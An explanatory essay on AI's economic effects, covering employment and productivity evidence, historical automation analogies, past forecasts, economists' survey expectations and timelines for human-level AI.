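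Other causes fit the timing too. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when US interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were starting to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Software jobs are among the most exposed to AI and were also among the most affected by that downturn. More graduates competing for the same jobs could also make it harder for young people to find work, even if employers' demand for workers stayed the same.

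Two broader studies found smaller effects. Davis (2026) found that since late 2022 employment has grown more slowly in highly exposed industries than in the rest of the economy, but that wages in those industries have not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found little change in the overall mix of occupations. Their result is compatible with a decline in employment among young workers. If people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs were 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall would remove only about 0.3 percent of all jobs.

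All four studies mainly measure the effects of older systems. In late 2025, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects, so AI had probably not replaced many young workers outright by then, but it could have helped senior staff do their work with fewer assistants. The studies don't measure what more capable systems have done since.

Company announcements are more recent but harder to interpret. In the first half of 2026, companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than 0.1 percent of US jobs. The true number could be higher, since many firms never give a reason for cuts or leave posts empty instead of laying people off. It could also be lower, since blaming AI for layoffs looks better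 than admitting to falling sales.

Demand for freelancers is also changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. This is early evidence that AI is creating new tasks for people, though both companies benefit from optimism about AI and work. The larger budgets also don't show whether freelancers who lost other work got the AI projects.

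### Profits and national productivity

In "The state of AI in 2026", a survey the consulting firm McKinsey published in August, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. The survey question doesn't measure the size of the effect. Profits can also stay flat when AI makes firms much more productive, if competition forces them to cut prices.

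The benefit would then go to customers, and some of it already does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning what it is worth to users beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year. GDP doesn't include this surplus, which is equal to about 0.6 percent of GDP.

The latest national productivity figure is poor evidence of anything as gradual as AI adoption, because it changed by 1.3 percentage points in a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A month later, the bureau revised the estimate to 4.9 percent, the fastest growth since 2020.

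| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

Productivity has grown faster in this business cycle than in the previous one, but the cycle began three years before ChatGPT appeared. Productivity growth over the past year was also close to its average since 1947.

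AI's contribution so far is probably too small to see in these numbers. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people use AI for 1.4 percent of work. With a labour share of 0.6 and the gain per task from their modest scenario, their formula gives a total rise in TFP of 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30, or about 0.25 percent. If the share of work is instead 5.7 percent, the survey estimate of the hours workers spend with AI, the rise is about 1 percent. Over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, these totals amount to roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year. Ordinary changes in demand can move productivity growth by more than that.

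### Which scenarios fit the data

General replacement of cognitive work can't already be under way unless the statistics are missing most of it. If AI had taken on another tenth of all US work during the past year, with the gain per task in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, it would have added 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.45, or 2.7 percent, to productivity. Total growth in output per hour was only 2.4 percent. Given the software study, it is also hard to maintain that AI has no effect on how much people produce.

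The data can't yet distinguish between the three scenarios for 2030. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on employment so far could mean that AI's impact will remain modest, or that a much larger change has only just begun.

The growth rate of AI use may give an earlier indication. The share of all work done with AI rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 4 percent at the start of 2030 in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. To reach these levels, the share would have to double about every 28, 14 or 9 months, respectively.

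The share of working hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 to 5.7 percent in the nine months to August 2025, which implies doubling about every 19 months. That pace lies between the modest and substantial scenarios, but hours are a different measure from the share of work. The survey also predates the large rise in scores on the freelance test, so growth in use could since have sped up enough to fit the extreme scenario.

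## Whether past automation supports a forecast of general replacement

General replacement would mean that AI does nearly all cognitive work, including kinds of work that don't exist yet. People who expect this and people who doubt it both cite the history of automation.

Doubters usually rely on a continuity argument:

1. Automation has always been partial. Machines took over some tasks and left others to people.
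2. New human work has always appeared.
3. AI is a form of automation.
4. So general replacement is unlikely.

The other side relies on a break argument:

1. People found new work because machines lacked general ability, meaning the capacity to learn almost any task.
2. AI will have that ability.
3. So AI could do the new work too, as soon as it appears.
4. So the historical record does not apply.

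### Testing the continuity argument

The first two premises fit the historical record well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines now do about four fifths of the tasks in US private business, yet far more people have jobs than in 1950. The second premise needs qualifying, because new tasks offset only about half of the labour displaced by automation in the US after 1987.

The third premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Two different rules fit the history. One is that new work for people always appears, whatever machines can do. The other is that it appears only while machines lack general ability. Bayes' rule gives the weight that the record should have in choosing between them:

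odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under the first rule / chance under the second)

No past machine had general ability, so both rules predict the same history. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone who thought the rules equally likely before looking at the record should still think so afterwards.

Earlier claims that automation had broken with past experience do count against new ones, though. The economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1952 that he did not see how new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job, as Acemoglu and Restrepo recall in *The race between machines and humans*. US employment has since more than doubled. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes Leontief arguing in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because earlier machines had replaced muscle but computers were replacing the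 human nervous system. This argument failed because the computers of 1982 could do so little. Anyone who makes it today needs evidence about what AI can do.

### Horses and tractors

In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) made his best-known comparison, predicting that people would become less important to production just as farm horses had before tractors replaced them all.

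The earlier history of horses makes the comparison more troubling. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. The human population grew only about four and a half times. Cars and tractors then took over the remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left. Yet someone in 1900 could reasonably have concluded from the earlier growth that better transport always creates more work for horses.

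The replacement of horses by tractors also shows why rising productivity is poor reassurance for workers. Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that the usual measure, output divided by the number of workers, gives a peculiar result when applied to horses. If a district harvests 10,000 tonnes of grain with 100 horses, and later harvests the same amount with 10 horses and some tractors, output per horse has risen tenfold just before the last horses are replaced.

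Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. This explains well why Leontief's 1952 prediction failed, but it is less useful for predicting the future, because the premise of the break argument is that people will not keep that advantage.

Leontief's reasoning was also narrower than his conclusion. In a passage that Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces, he argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, but a great deal of work doesn't consist of following specific instructions. Machine learning has since made the comparison with horses more apt, because a system can now learn a task that nobody has written instructions for.

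Unlike horses, people can also own shares in the machines, and they can vote to tax the machines or to pass laws that reserve some work for humans. Shares and taxes protect people's incomes, but they do not make employers need people's work.

### Testing the break argument

The first premise of the break argument is that people kept working because machines couldn't do the new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo also think this, but the premise leaves out other reasons. Cheaper services raised demand for some workers, such as bank tellers, and some customers and laws required a person. These reasons could still apply once machines can do the new tasks.

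The second premise is a forecast, and much depends on how one defines general ability. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for people in all work, including any new tasks that arise. If AI meets that definition, the third step follows, and the dispute is about whether and when anyone will build such AI.

Current systems don't meet it, as their results on freelance projects and on Epoch AI's own work show, but they are improving at many kinds of work at once. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks, for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the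 success rate will reach 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

That standard was only "minimally sufficient" quality, and the study covered only tasks that suit language models, so even 97 percent would fall well short of general ability. More importantly, the study found that progress came steadily across many tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. In the past, displaced workers could move to tasks that machines did badly. If AI improves at nearly all text-based work at the same time, a clerk who retrains as a paralegal will still face competition from AI.

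The third step is about what AI *could* do, but firms might still hire people for work that AI can do. One reason is that customers may want a person, for example at a concert or in a restaurant. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the US labour force by 2050 if AI advances rapidly. But customers' preference for a person usually depends on the price. A patient may prefer to hear test results from a doctor, but not if it costs an extra $200. This preference also offers little protection to jobs such as bookkeeping, where customers rarely meet the worker.

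Scarce computing is another reason. Suppose an AI system and a person can each write market analyses or handle customers' calls:

| | Analyses an hour | Calls an hour | Analyses given up for each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI system is better at both tasks, but the person has a comparative advantage in calls. If an analysis sells for $10, an hour of AI time earns $200, and the system's owner won't use it for calls that pay less than $50 each. A person who handles two calls an hour can then earn up to $100. If computing becomes so plentiful that an analysis sells for 20 cents, an hour of AI time earns $4. The owner will then use the system for calls at $1 each, and the person can earn no more than $2 an hour. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, which supports Barnett's point that comparative advantage sets no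 lower limit on wages.

*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Restrepo likewise expects people to keep doing some work, such as live performance, because computing will have more valuable uses. The break argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its proponents usually draw. If AI gains general ability, history is no guarantee of good wages, but many people may still have jobs.

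### Rapid and general replacement

A forecast of rapid, general replacement concerns both how much work AI will take over and how soon. Tractors and cars replaced horses in nearly all their work, but this took about half a century. Dial telephones replaced most of a city's young operators almost overnight, but only in that one occupation.

Past automation is much more useful for forecasting how fast AI will be adopted than whether it will generally replace human labour. Obstacles such as existing equipment, legal liability and the need to check results slowed the adoption of electric motors and now slow that of AI. A more generally capable AI would still face these obstacles, though it would overcome some of them faster.

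Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that AI will have general ability by 2030 and, judging by past adoption, a 20 percent chance that firms would then hand over most cognitive work within five years. The chance of both is 10 percent. The history of adoption is evidence for the 20 percent figure but almost none for the 50 percent figure. The slow spread of electrification is therefore a reason to doubt general replacement by 2035, but not by 2070.

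### How past forecasts turned out

People have predicted machines with general ability before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1985 machines were still far from this. Simon didn't expect such machines to cause mass unemployment, because he thought people would keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage.

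"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson from a group of academics, writers and activists, warned that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and called for a guaranteed income. US unemployment instead fell from about 5 percent that year to 3.5 percent in 1969. Unlike Simon, who had overestimated future machines, the memorandum overestimated the effect of existing machines on jobs.

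The most quoted figure comes from "The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47 percent of US workers were in occupations with a more than 70 percent probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to estimate the probability for each of 702 occupations from how much dexterity, creativity and social skill it needs. They thought computers might be able to do the high-probability jobs within perhaps a decade or two, but explicitly did not estimate how many jobs firms would automate. People nevertheless often repeat the figure as a prediction that 47 percent of US jobs would disappear. Other researchers later rated the tasks within each job and put the share of jobs at high risk at 9 percent.

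The ranking of occupations in "The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) has held up less well than the paper's headline estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The paper gave telemarketers a 99 percent probability of automation and developers of software applications about 4 percent, yet AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop AI.

Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among the five predictions it could settle. The failures include the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A low score is unsurprising because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions.

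*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared more careful forecasts with what happened. The first two rows of the table are Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
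| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The revenue forecast came from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The last forecast was the median answer of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

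Todd, like most other forecasters, had also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Since 2025, forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do but not its effect on the economy. Eighteen months is a short period to judge from, and mathematics and programming are the fields where AI has advanced most.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of what economists expect AI to do to growth and work. From October 2025 to February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030:

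- *Slow.* AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- *Moderate.* AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- *Rapid.* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, the economists gave the scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. The table shows their median forecasts for the US economy, with growth as a five-year average.

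| | Recent | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

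All the groups expected growth of about 2.5 percent in 2030, against the 2 percent typical of official and private forecasts. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median forecasts of growth in 2050 were 4.0 percent among superforecasters, 4.5 percent among the public and 5.3 percent among AI experts. The economists were much less sure of their forecasts for this scenario, and Karger and colleagues report an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in 2050. They also attribute roughly half of the scenario's fall in labour-force participation, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

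The economists' written explanations closely follow the continuity argument. They noted that electricity, cars and computers took decades to affect productivity, and they also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. But slow adoption alone can't easily explain their forecast for 2050, because by then firms would have had 20 years to adopt machines that matched people on cost and reliability. The economists must also expect weak links to persist or people to find other work.

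One of the forecasts already looks too low. If the share of working hours in which people use generative AI kept growing as it did in the nine months to August 2025, it would reach the economists' forecast for 2030 around the end of 2026.

The economists disagreed mostly about AI's economic effects. In their forecasts of growth in 2050, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 19 percent of the total variation, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. An earlier analysis by Cunningham found instead that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

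The result depends partly on who took part. If two economists both expect rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10 percent chance and the other 20 percent, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.1 points. If both expected 30 percent growth in that scenario, the same disagreement would make their forecasts differ by almost 3 points. Few people in the sample expected explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that it may not represent the most extreme views in the industry. They add that the survey displayed past data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to the historical trend.

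The fieldwork also ended before AI's score on the freelance test rose sixfold and before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. The economists would probably give the rapid scenario a probability above 14 percent today, but their economic forecasts might change less. A separate expert panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

### When human-level AI might arrive

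Surveys of AI researchers are a weak guide to the timing of automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey in which the median date for AI outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for full automation of labour was 2116. AI Impacts defines both milestones as the point when machines *could* do the work better and more cheaply, the first for every task and the second for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

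The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expects human-level AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

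Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if such acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

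Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only one company, and Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in the same month.

The group's forecasts have moved a lot within a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automating programming at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes to the forecasts. Under its most aggressive model, a speed-up of 1.7 times by November had less than a 4 percent chance. METR's higher-than-expected estimate may mean that the model was too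 cautious, but the estimate may also be too high, and its range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough to allow for that.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The economists' rapid scenario requires capable robots, but AI could automate all white-collar work without them. The AI Futures Project's dates are for when AI that can do this exists, whereas the economists were also predicting what firms would do with it over the following 20 years.
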